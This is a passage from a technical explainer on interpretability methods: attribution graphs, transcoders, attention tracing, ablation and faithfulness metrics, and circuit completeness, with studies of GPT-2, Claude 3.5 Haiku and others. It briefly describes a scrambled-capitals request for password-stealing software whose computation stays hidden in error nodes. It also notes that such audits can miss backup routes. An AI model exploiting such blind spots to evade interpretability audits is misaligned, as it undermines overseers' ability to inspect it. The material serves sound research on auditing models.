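| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Published diagrams are usually smaller than the pruned graph. Researchers choose the nodes that seem most interesting and group similar features by hand into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. The 0.70 score therefore applies to the pruned graph, and the published diagram covers less.

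*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes how Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, scores the smaller diagram by counting only the influence that passes through grouped features. Anyone who relies on a diagram should ask for this score as well as the full graph's score.

A reviewer can undo pruning by returning to the full graph, but has no similar way to see what is inside an error node. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled capital letters, for password-stealing software. The model refused, and the graph contained features related to refusal. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated those features. The transcoder's training data probably included little text like this. That is a problem for safety work because attacks often rely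 on unusual inputs.

### Why the model attended where it did

An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, and the resulting scores determine how much weight each position gets. Freezing attention keeps these weights but leaves out the comparison that produced them, so the graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why each position got the weight it did.

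Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. These edges are accurate, but they do not show why the model attended to that word.

The same gap is more serious in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model correctly chooses option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the list of options but omits the important part, how the model identified 1945 as correct.

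A graph of the file-deleting agent could be equally uninformative. If the agent's log contained two folder names, the graph might show that the agent copied the wrong one from a note at token 8,000, but not why it attended to that note instead of the one with the right name. Steering experiments would not necessarily reveal this gap, because Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention patterns fixed when they changed features.

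Anthropic's researchers had already tried to make attention readable. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe training a wider copy of an attention layer. This produced some readable heads, but the researchers could not solve the training problems they ran into. They also trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers, which showed where information arrived but not why the heads had attended to its source.

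*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) describes a way to add the missing explanation of why an attention head attends to a particular token. The residual stream at each position is approximately a sum of features, so a head's attention score is a sum over pairs of features, one from the current position and one from the earlier position, plus terms for biases and errors. Listing the largest pairs shows why the head attended to a token. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge, so they know which heads to examine.

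For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as the word after "Aunt". When Kamath and colleagues removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the key side of the later heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended more to tokens with "correct answer" features. Suppressing those features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. However, error nodes still hid the earlier computation that determined which option was correct.

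The choice of attention head can also determine the model's answer. For example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, similar features on "banana" led to the features behind the answer, and nothing about them explained why the answers differed. The answers differed because one set of heads carried information forward when the colour fitted the object, and another set did so when it did not. When Kamath and colleagues replaced the yellow features that these heads received with red ones on the yellow prompt, the answer switched to "No".

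This method has drawbacks. Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders to separate the contributions of individual heads, so edges through MLP layers were no longer linear and might apply only very close to the prompt. Positions also compete for attention, so a head may attend to one token partly because something lowered the score of another. Researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

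OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, instead used complete replacement models, which copy attention layers as well as MLP layers. Lorsa, the attention part, has many more heads than the original layer but activates only a few at each token. According to *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), each head writes in a single direction, much like a feature in a sparse autoencoder. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced that Neuronpedia users could generate attribution graphs of this kind for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Each attention node has a list of the feature pairs that explain where it attended.

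Copying attention shows why the model attends where it does, but it adds reconstruction error. Kamath and colleagues tried two related designs and found that errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. A complete replacement model therefore needs its own completeness and replacement scores, even though it covers more kinds of computation.

### Features that were inactive

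An attribution graph contains only features that were active on the prompt, but a model's answer may depend on a feature that stayed inactive. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and questions suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model made up an answer, researchers need to know what turned the "can't answer" features off, but the graph omits those inactive features by default.

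Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +5 from the form of a question and −6 from features for a familiar name. Its total is −1, so it is inactive and has no node in the graph. Without the −6, the feature would be active and the model might decline to answer. The suppression was decisive, but the graph doesn't show it. Likewise, if the file-deleting agent normally asks for confirmation and something suppressed that habit, a graph of the delete command could show what led to every word and still omit the most important cause.

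Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect it matters, but finding the right one among tens of millions is difficult. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and narrowed the search to features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. A similar comparison for the agent would use a run in which it did ask for confirmation. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest searching for features that would become active after a single ablation, which would not require a matching prompt.

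### When the copy takes different steps

A local replacement model can reproduce each layer's output but compute it differently. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the activity of the 18-layer model and its local replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a normalised squared error of about 0.4 and a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The differences grew over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. A claim about two neighbouring steps therefore has better support than a claim about a long chain.

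Another test was more encouraging. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how other features in the original model responded. These responses had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted by the graphs.

Steering experiments on individual features are weaker evidence than they may seem. With attention frozen, changing a feature is almost certain to have the predicted effect on the features it directly influences, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge between them. Only the indirect effects are a real test. The researchers also often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its original value before the output changed, and they usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect. Such an experiment can show that a feature can change an answer, but the feature may not have determined the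 answer in the original run.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can learn a step that the original model does not take. The original network computes absolute values, using one neuron for each number's positive values and another for its negative values. Transcoders normally found the same solution. Olah then repeated a single input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that recognised this entire input and produced the entire output. The original network has no such feature, but the sparsity loss favours one active feature over three.

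Olah removed the false feature by also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, which describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. Some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as preliminary, and it is unclear how well the fix would work in a large language model.

Cross-layer transcoders can also miss intermediate steps in a model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a hand-built network with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1. The first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. The second layer is active only if both pairs differ. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs, and it reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup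 table that wrote the final result directly. Transcoders trained separately for each layer kept the intermediate step.

An attribution graph of this copy would have no error nodes, so its completeness and replacement scores would both be 1. But the graph would omit the second step, which is necessary in the original network.

The sparsity loss encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the combined length of a feature's output vectors. Writing equally long vectors to four layers instead of one only doubles this length, since √4 = 2. Using one early feature for several layers therefore adds less to the loss than activating a new feature in each.

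Language models show signs of the same problem. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, continues the text of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The separate transcoders suggested a mix of memorisation and general grammar, including features for lists of present-tense verbs, while the cross-layer transcoder suggested memorisation alone.

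Steering the verb features changed the prediction to "selling" in the MIT licence, and shifted it towards words such as "publishing" and "printing" in an invented licence with a similar list. This suggests, but does not prove, that the grammar features are real and that the cross-layer transcoder missed them. Nobody knows the true circuit, and separate transcoders can also show structure that the model doesn't have.

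A reviewer who wants to know whether a model reasoned or recalled an answer needs the intermediate steps missing from the graph, even if the graph leads to correct predictions on new inputs. One reader of the work argued that a difference in mechanism matters only if it makes those predictions wrong. That standard may be enough for someone who wants to forecast the model's behaviour.

Goodfire compared a cross-layer transcoder with a circuit that Hanna and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 Small in 2023. The model favours later years when completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and the earlier study had found neurons that compare possible endings with the start year. Goodfire found relevant features in its transcoder, but one of the most influential favoured large numbers almost regardless of the start year, and another contributed only when the start year was 1711. These look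 more like a rule of thumb and an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. However, Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt, and using more prompts might have produced a cleaner circuit.

### Tracing the model's own neurons

Researchers can avoid reconstruction errors by tracing the model's own neurons instead of learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this can be practical, though many had assumed it would need far too many neurons. They used the values inside each MLP layer, before the layer shrinks them to the size of the residual stream, and estimated each neuron's importance with a more efficient method. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for verbs that agree with their subjects when the other MLP neurons were held at their average values.

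This removes the error nodes and the risk that a trained copy uses a mechanism the original model does not. The method still freezes attention patterns when it calculates influence, so it does not explain attention. It also treats each neuron's response as linear around the prompt under study, so the estimated influences may not hold after a large change.

Selection also remains a problem. To study how the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high influence, then picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer. The 23 neurons give a readable account of the reasoning, but the diagram leaves out the other 234, which also passed the threshold for influence.

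## Testing whether a circuit is enough on its own

Once researchers have picked out a circuit, a small set of parts such as the 23 neurons in Arora and colleagues' diagram, they can test whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. They ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the output with the full model's. Faithfulness measures how closely the two outputs match.

The test gives its clearest results on models built to be readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small models trained on Python code with most of their connections held at zero. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in an early MLP layer detect the opening mark and its type, and an attention head carries the type to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.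 When every other node was frozen at its average activity, the model still did the task almost perfectly.

Circuits in ordinary models are larger and reproduce the behaviour less exactly, so researchers report a score. Arora and colleagues use a common formula:

*faithfulness = (circuit's result − result with everything ablated) / (full model's result − result with everything ablated)*

The result can be any measure of performance, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Suppose this difference is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, and 3.3 with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.80.

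The whole model would score 1 as its own circuit, so the score means little without the circuit's size. Researchers often test circuits of many sizes and average the scores, and the choice of average can change which search method scores higher. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compared two methods on a grammar task. The first found very small circuits that recovered the behaviour. The second method's circuits recovered nothing until they held about 1% of the model's parts, and then exceeded the full model's performance. The second method scored higher on a standard average, 1.01 to 0.94. The first scored higher, 0.76 to 0.59, on an average that gives more weight to small circuits and no credit for exceeding the full model.

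### Choosing what replaces the missing parts

Zero ablation, which sets a part's output to zero, is the simplest choice, but zero is an arbitrary value. A part may never output zero in normal use, so the parts that depend on it can receive inputs unlike any they received in training. The part's mean output over a set of prompts is usually more typical. Resampling uses the part's output from another prompt, so it only uses values the model has produced.

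*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling. When researchers leave a part out of a circuit, they usually mean that the behaviour doesn't need the information the part's activity carries about this particular prompt, rather than that the model ignores the part altogether. Resampling removes that information but keeps the activity's normal range and variation, while replacing the activity with zeros or its mean removes the variation as well.

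The choice of replacement activity also affects what the circuit has to compute. GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". If the replacement activity comes from similar sentences with other names, the ablated parts still carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Replacing the activity with zeros removes that information too, so the circuit must also determine that a name is needed.

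Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same problem in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. The program reports what share of the characters so far are x's. One connection in the model matters only because it carries the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same on every prompt, so resampling leaves them intact and the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing the connection's output with zeros removes them, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Even when the program is known, which circuit is correct depends on the choice of ablation.

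The source of the replacement activity matters in an audit. Suppose researchers propose a circuit to explain why a model refuses a harmful request. If they take replacement activity from other harmful requests, the ablated parts of the model still carry the information that the request is harmful. The researchers could then wrongly conclude that the circuit can produce the refusal alone. Replacement activity from harmless requests would provide a better test.

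### Choosing what to ablate and how to compare outputs

A researcher can ablate whole nodes, such as attention heads, or the connections between them. Ablating a node changes what every later node receives from it, while ablating a connection affects only one of those later nodes. If the proposed circuit is a set of connections, the test should keep only those connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen nodes can greatly inflate accuracy.

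The outputs can then be compared in three common ways:

*logit difference recovered = (circuit's right logit − circuit's wrong logit) / (model's right logit − model's wrong logit) × 100%*

*KL divergence = sum over tokens of p × ln(p / q), where p is the model's probability for a token and q is the circuit's*

*agreement = share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give the same answer*

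The logit difference concentrates on the choice under study and responds to small changes, but it ignores every other token. The following example uses three possible next tokens:

| | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Circuit | 8 | 5 | 9 |

The difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3 in both rows, so the circuit recovers 100% of it. But the circuit's top answer is "the". KL divergence compares the probabilities of all the tokens and is 0 only when they are identical. Here it is about 1.17.

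A circuit can still have the lower KL divergence when its answer differs from the full model's. Suppose the full model gives two answers probabilities of 52% and 48%. A circuit that gives them 48% and 52% has a divergence of 0.003 but picks the other answer. A circuit that gives them 80% and 20% has a divergence of 0.196 but picks the same answer as the model. The second circuit would score higher on agreement, which is what a reviewer wants if only the decision matters. However, agreement does not measure how close a circuit came to changing its answer, so it needs more prompts to separate two similar circuits.

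### Testing what each part computes

Unlike the standard test, causal scrubbing also checks claims about what the parts of a circuit do. Suppose a model reads three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is above 3. A researcher proposes that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant.

If this hypothesis is right, A should play the same role for the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because both begin with a number above 3. The researcher can therefore replace A's activity on one input with its activity on the other. C's activity can come from any input. Causal scrubbing works back from the output and makes every kind of replacement the hypothesis allows, all in the same run. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

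Redwood Research measured performance by loss, which is lower when predictions are better:

*loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − model's loss) × 100%*

Random loss is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the prompts. With a random loss of 6.0, a model loss of 2.0 and a scrubbed loss of 3.0, the hypothesis recovers 75% of the difference between the random loss and the model loss.

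The method exposed gaps in explanations that had seemed good. Redwood Research tested three claims about how a small transformer judged whether a string of parentheses was balanced, and together they recovered 72%. Leaving out one of the more specific claims raised the figure to 84% or 88%, depending on which, since a vaguer hypothesis allows fewer replacements. The standard two-head account of how a model continues repeated text recovered only 35% on web text where such copying was likely to help. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by adding details to the account, such as letting the second head match three tokens in a row instead of one.

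The team later became unsure how to interpret these percentages. In the discussion below the original post, one member called the earlier confidence about what "loss explained" means "a substantial mistake". An explanation that scores 50% might be basically wrong, or it might be mostly right but lack several minor factors. A score of 95% would have been more reassuring, but the team had no principled threshold.

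Buck Shlegeris, who co-developed causal scrubbing, still considered it the most reasonable measure in a later review. But he doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and recommended judging tools by whether they help with practical tasks. One reply reported that an explanation of a toy network for modular arithmetic had held up well under causal scrubbing. The percentages are useful for comparing two hypotheses about the same behaviour, but a single percentage is hard to interpret.

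Even a result of 100% would not prove an explanation complete, because omissions can cancel out. Suppose the explained parts add 4.0 to an answer's score, one unexplained path adds 1.0, and another subtracts 1.0. The full model and the explained parts both score 4.0, so the explanation appears complete. If another prompt activates only the unexplained path that subtracts, the explained parts will score higher than the full model. Redwood Research warns of a similar case, in which some parts of a model suppress a rule of thumb when it does not apply.

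### How much the score depends on the test

In 2024, Miller and colleagues showed how much these choices can change a single circuit's score. They retested the best-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, which produces "Mary" in sentences like the one about flowers. Its discoverers had ablated whole nodes at particular token positions by replacing their outputs with means, and found that the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference.

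Ablating connections instead of nodes gave much higher scores. The version closest to the discoverers' hypothesis, with specific connections at specific token positions, had a median score well over 100%. Resampling gave lower scores than using means, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating at specific ones. Some combinations produced scores below zero, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name. Miller and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method.

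The order of averaging matters too. Suppose the circuit has these results on two prompts:

| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 | 187.5% |

Dividing one average by the other gives 100%, while averaging the percentages gives 187.5%. The circuit produces a difference of the wrong size on both prompts, but the errors cancel in the first calculation. Real scores on individual prompts also vary widely. Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, so they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

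This is a particular problem when explaining a single decision. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) searched for circuits behind a model's answers to single exam questions. Their baseline was the model's result on an altered question that lacked the key information, rather than its result with everything ablated. On one question, the full model's result was −0.04 on the original and −0.16 on the altered version, while the circuit's result was 0.10. The usual formula gave a faithfulness of 2.15, because dividing by the small gap between the model's two results magnified the error.

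Wu and Barez propose a score that treats results above and below the full model's in the same way:

*bounded faithfulness = 1 − |model's result − circuit's result| / |model's result − model's result on the altered question|, with a minimum of 0*

The same circuit then scores 0. On average, circuits with 1.3% of a model's connections scored about 0.6 on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The bounded score is easier to average and compare, but it doesn't show how badly the worst circuits fail. A reviewer should still check whether the circuit gave the same answer as the model.

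### When the worse circuit scores higher

Faithfulness scores can mislead even when researchers use one test consistently. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither benefited from keeping more of the model. The researchers scored the circuits by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts. They used resampling throughout. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts.

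Geng and colleagues started with existing circuits to separate the score from any search method. They replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of the components with others from outside the circuit. Four tasks used circuits that earlier researchers had found in trained language models, and ten used small models with a known mechanism.

With resampling, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits in the four language-model tasks. In one of these tasks, Greater-Than, GPT-2 Small has to complete a range of years with a later year. Geng and colleagues counted any later year as correct, even if the full model chose a different one. On this task, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs with resampling but 53.4% with zeros, which is worse than chance. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit did an average of 25.5 percentage points worse on the new prompts.

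Zeros sometimes worked better than means. When Geng and colleagues compared the circuit for choosing "Mary" with edited versions of it, they misranked 33.9% of the pairs using means and 3.9% using zeros.

They then ran four automated search methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits that each method found. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. On the four language-model tasks, the results were:

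| Search method | Misranked with resampling | Average loss | Misranked with means | Misranked with zeros | Average loss with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 23.1% | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 25.2% | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 18.8% | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

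In a misranked pair, the loss is how much worse the higher-scoring circuit did on the new prompts than the other circuit. With resampling, the loss was about one or two percentage points. On a test of 100 prompts, that is a difference of one or two prompts, so chance may explain some of these errors. The two measures can also disagree for good reason, as in the example with probabilities of 52% and 48%. The errors are more worrying when the loss is large, as it was for Edge-SP with zeros.

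Changing the scoring formula did not solve the problem. With resampling, logit difference misranked 16.4% of the circuit pairs from all four methods, and KL divergence misranked 18.0%. Across all three kinds of ablation, KL divergence, logit difference and a similar measure based on probabilities together favoured the worse circuit in about 8% of comparisons, so agreement among several scores does not guarantee a correct ranking.

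### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to what they call context distortion. Ablating the parts outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so those parts run on inputs that may never occur in normal use.

Suppose circuit A includes a head that promotes the right answer only if a signal from outside the circuit is above 1. The signal is normally 3, so the head works. Zero ablation sets the signal to 0, so the head does nothing. Circuit B lacks this head and reproduces the model's answers less well in normal conditions, but it may score higher in the test because it does not depend on the signal.

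To check this explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error also appeared on the new prompts. They left both circuits unchanged but restored some of the full model's original signals around them. For each pair, they tried up to 50 sets of signals, counting a set as a success only if it corrected the ranking on both the original and the new prompts. At least one set succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of missing signals, typically those going into a single component.

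The experiment is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the errors, although with 50 attempts per pair, chance could have affected the results somewhat. It does not settle whether those signals belong in the circuit. If circuit A's head cannot work without the outside signal, a critic could say the circuit is incomplete and deserved its low score. Geng and colleagues suggest that future search methods should record such dependencies and test whether their sources belong in the circuit.

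Geng and colleagues judge which circuit is better with an ablation test that replaces everything outside the circuit with activity from other prompts, so context distortion can affect this test too. They acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. When the score uses zeros or means, some of the disagreement may also arise because the test uses a different kind of ablation. A researcher who wants a circuit to include the parts that recognise the task might have good reason to prefer zeros.

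The models with known mechanisms provide some support for the yardstick. The known mechanisms matched 97.3% to 100% of the full models' answers, and agreement generally fell as Geng and colleagues replaced more of the mechanisms' components. On one of these tasks, zero ablation misranked the known mechanism and an edited version in 72% of comparisons. The higher-scoring circuit matched 61 percentage points fewer answers on average, which is hard to dismiss as a difference of purpose. The evidence is weaker for some published circuits, such as one for completing Python documentation that matched only 34% of its model's answers.

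A reviewer can reduce the risk by asking for scores under at least two kinds of ablation and for the level of agreement on prompts not used in the search. If the best-scoring circuit depends on the kind of ablation, the score alone cannot justify choosing one circuit over another.

### Whether the circuit is specific to the task

A circuit may score well because it contains parts that the model needs for almost everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this by ablating each task's circuit and measuring how much performance dropped on other tasks. They used five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions.

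*specificity gap = drop in a task's accuracy after ablating its own circuit − average drop after ablating the other tasks' circuits*

If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating circuits for other tasks lowers it by an average of 58, the gap is 2 points. The addition circuit is then important for addition, but hardly more important than circuits for other tasks, such as answering science questions.

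Li and Subramani found gaps about this small for circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers, averaging 0.7 points with one search method and 5.4 with another. The circuits had many of the same components. In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the token that marks the start of the text.

Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani found that units appearing in the circuits of at least half of a task's prompts typically made up 78% to 89% of a prompt's circuit when the units were heads and layers, but only about 4% when they were neurons. We can therefore learn little from circuits of heads and layers about what distinguishes one task from another, and circuits of neurons vary too much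 to give a single account of a task. A smaller test with sparse autoencoder features gave results close to those for neurons.

A model may use the same components for many tasks, so shared parts are not necessarily a mistake. Li and Subramani ablated components by replacing their values with zeros, which could have exaggerated the damage, but their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean values. Still, their results limit what a circuit can explain. If ablating a proposed circuit for deleting files also stops an agent from adding numbers, the circuit probably contains general-purpose components, and it would not explain why the agent chose to delete anything.

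Vaidyanathan and colleagues build this check into a score by subtracting the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. On four of five tasks, one version of EAP-IG was among the best methods for finding heads in Qwen3-1.7B whose removal disrupted the target task. But its score was negative on three tasks, meaning that removing the heads damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the target. The same heads kept appearing near the top of its rankings, whatever the task.

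### What a high score supports

A high score on new prompts under suitable ablations is good evidence that a circuit can produce the output, but not that the full model relies on that circuit alone. Suppose an answer needs a score of at least 1.5, and a traced path and an untraced path each contribute 2.0. The traced path passes a test based on agreement because it is enough to produce the answer. But the untraced path is also enough, so removing the traced one would leave the answer unchanged.

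*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a case of this kind in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers kept one set of attention heads and set all the others to zero. On several languages, this preserved more of the model's accuracy than keeping only the proposed circuit. Yet removing that set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The other heads may have been able to do the same work, or some of them may have interfered with the set until the researchers zeroed them.

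Search methods can also favour circuits that work alone over circuits that the model depends on. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method, which trains by ablating the circuit, with one that trains by ablating everything outside it. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the other method found the more faithful circuit in eight, but removing their method's circuit did more damage in 12.

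Researchers have to remove a circuit and leave everything else running to find out whether the model depends on it. When Gao and colleagues did this with their sparse models, performance fell sharply, so no other part of the network could fully replace the circuit. Larger models trained in the usual way often have parts that can fully replace a removed circuit.

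## Looking for parallel and backup routes the trace missed

If a model has two routes to an answer and each is enough alone, only ablating both destroys the behaviour. A researcher who ablates one part at a time could therefore conclude that neither route matters. A researcher who finds only one route will get a perfect faithfulness score for it and may never discover the other.

Completeness is a test for such omissions. The researcher removes the same parts from the circuit and from the full model, then checks whether the two still behave alike:

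*incompleteness = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|*

Here F is performance on the task, C is the circuit, M is the full model, and K is any set of parts from the circuit. The symbol ∖ means "without". If F is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and the circuit consists of route 1 only, the scores are:

| Parts removed (K) | Circuit without K | Full model without K | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
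| Route 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With nothing removed, the test measures faithfulness, and the circuit passes. With the known route removed, incompleteness is 1, the worst possible score. A researcher who doesn't know about route 2 can therefore discover that the circuit is missing something, although the test doesn't identify what.

Route 2 might be a parallel route that is always active, or a backup that becomes active only when route 1 fails. An inactive backup played no part in the model's answer, so an explanation of that answer can leave it out. But someone who wants to stop the behaviour by disabling route 1 needs to know about route 2 either way.

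### The indirect-object circuit

The completeness test comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which found the circuit for choosing "Mary" in GPT-2 Small. In its prompts, as in the earlier one about flowers, two people go somewhere together and the model has to name the one who receives something from the other. Over 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

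A person could solve the task by listing the names, discarding any that appears twice, and choosing the one left over. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that do roughly this. They worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces a head's activity only along chosen paths to later parts of the model. The resulting circuit had 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class of heads | Role |
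|---|---|
| Previous token | Mark the token after the first "John" with the name before it |
| Duplicate token | Signal at the second "John" that the name has appeared before |
| Induction | Give the same signal, using the mark left by the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
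| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the names they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Raise the score of "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

The researchers found the backup heads by accident. They had identified three name movers and wanted to check for further copies, so they ablated all three at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching with the three heads still ablated and found the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the answer. Before the ablation, four of these behaved much like name movers. The other four behaved differently, such as by attending equally to both names.

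Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria, including faithfulness and minimality. On faithfulness, the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. Minimality requires that removing each head changes the result once some other set of heads is gone. The other heads have to be removed first because a backup can look useless while the main route is intact, like route 2 in the example with two routes. Every head in the circuit passed, though some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

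Completeness was harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets. The researchers chose K at random, by removing a whole class of heads, and with a greedy search that added one head at a time to maximize the incompleteness score. Random sets and whole classes gave low scores, which suggested the circuit was complete. The greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation, so Wang and colleagues knew the circuit was incomplete but couldn't tell what was missing.

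They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, but removing random sets of heads or whole classes of them was enough to show it was incomplete. These easy removals can therefore detect a poor circuit, but passing them doesn't show that a better circuit is complete.

Niels and Iván, who analysed these criteria in a research training programme, noted that a circuit can get a bad incompleteness score because it contains too much. Suppose one node does the whole task and two others always output +1 and −1, which cancel. A circuit with the useful node and the +1 node performs badly, but it becomes complete if the researcher removes the +1 node. They also noted that the formula requires a circuit to contain every backup, which they consider a debatable design decision. The requirement is sensible for a safety claim, because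 a backup can preserve the behaviour when someone tries to disable it.

### How much of the loss the model makes up

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. *The Hydra Effect* ruled this out as a general explanation by finding similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. The researchers ablated one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, ablating layer 18 made the attention heads in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which usually lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less.

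In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. An attention layer that contributed 1.0 would therefore appear to contribute only about 0.3 when ablated. At layer 23 of 32, the removed layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the response across prompts, and nearly all of that response came from the MLP layers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text:

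*self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect*

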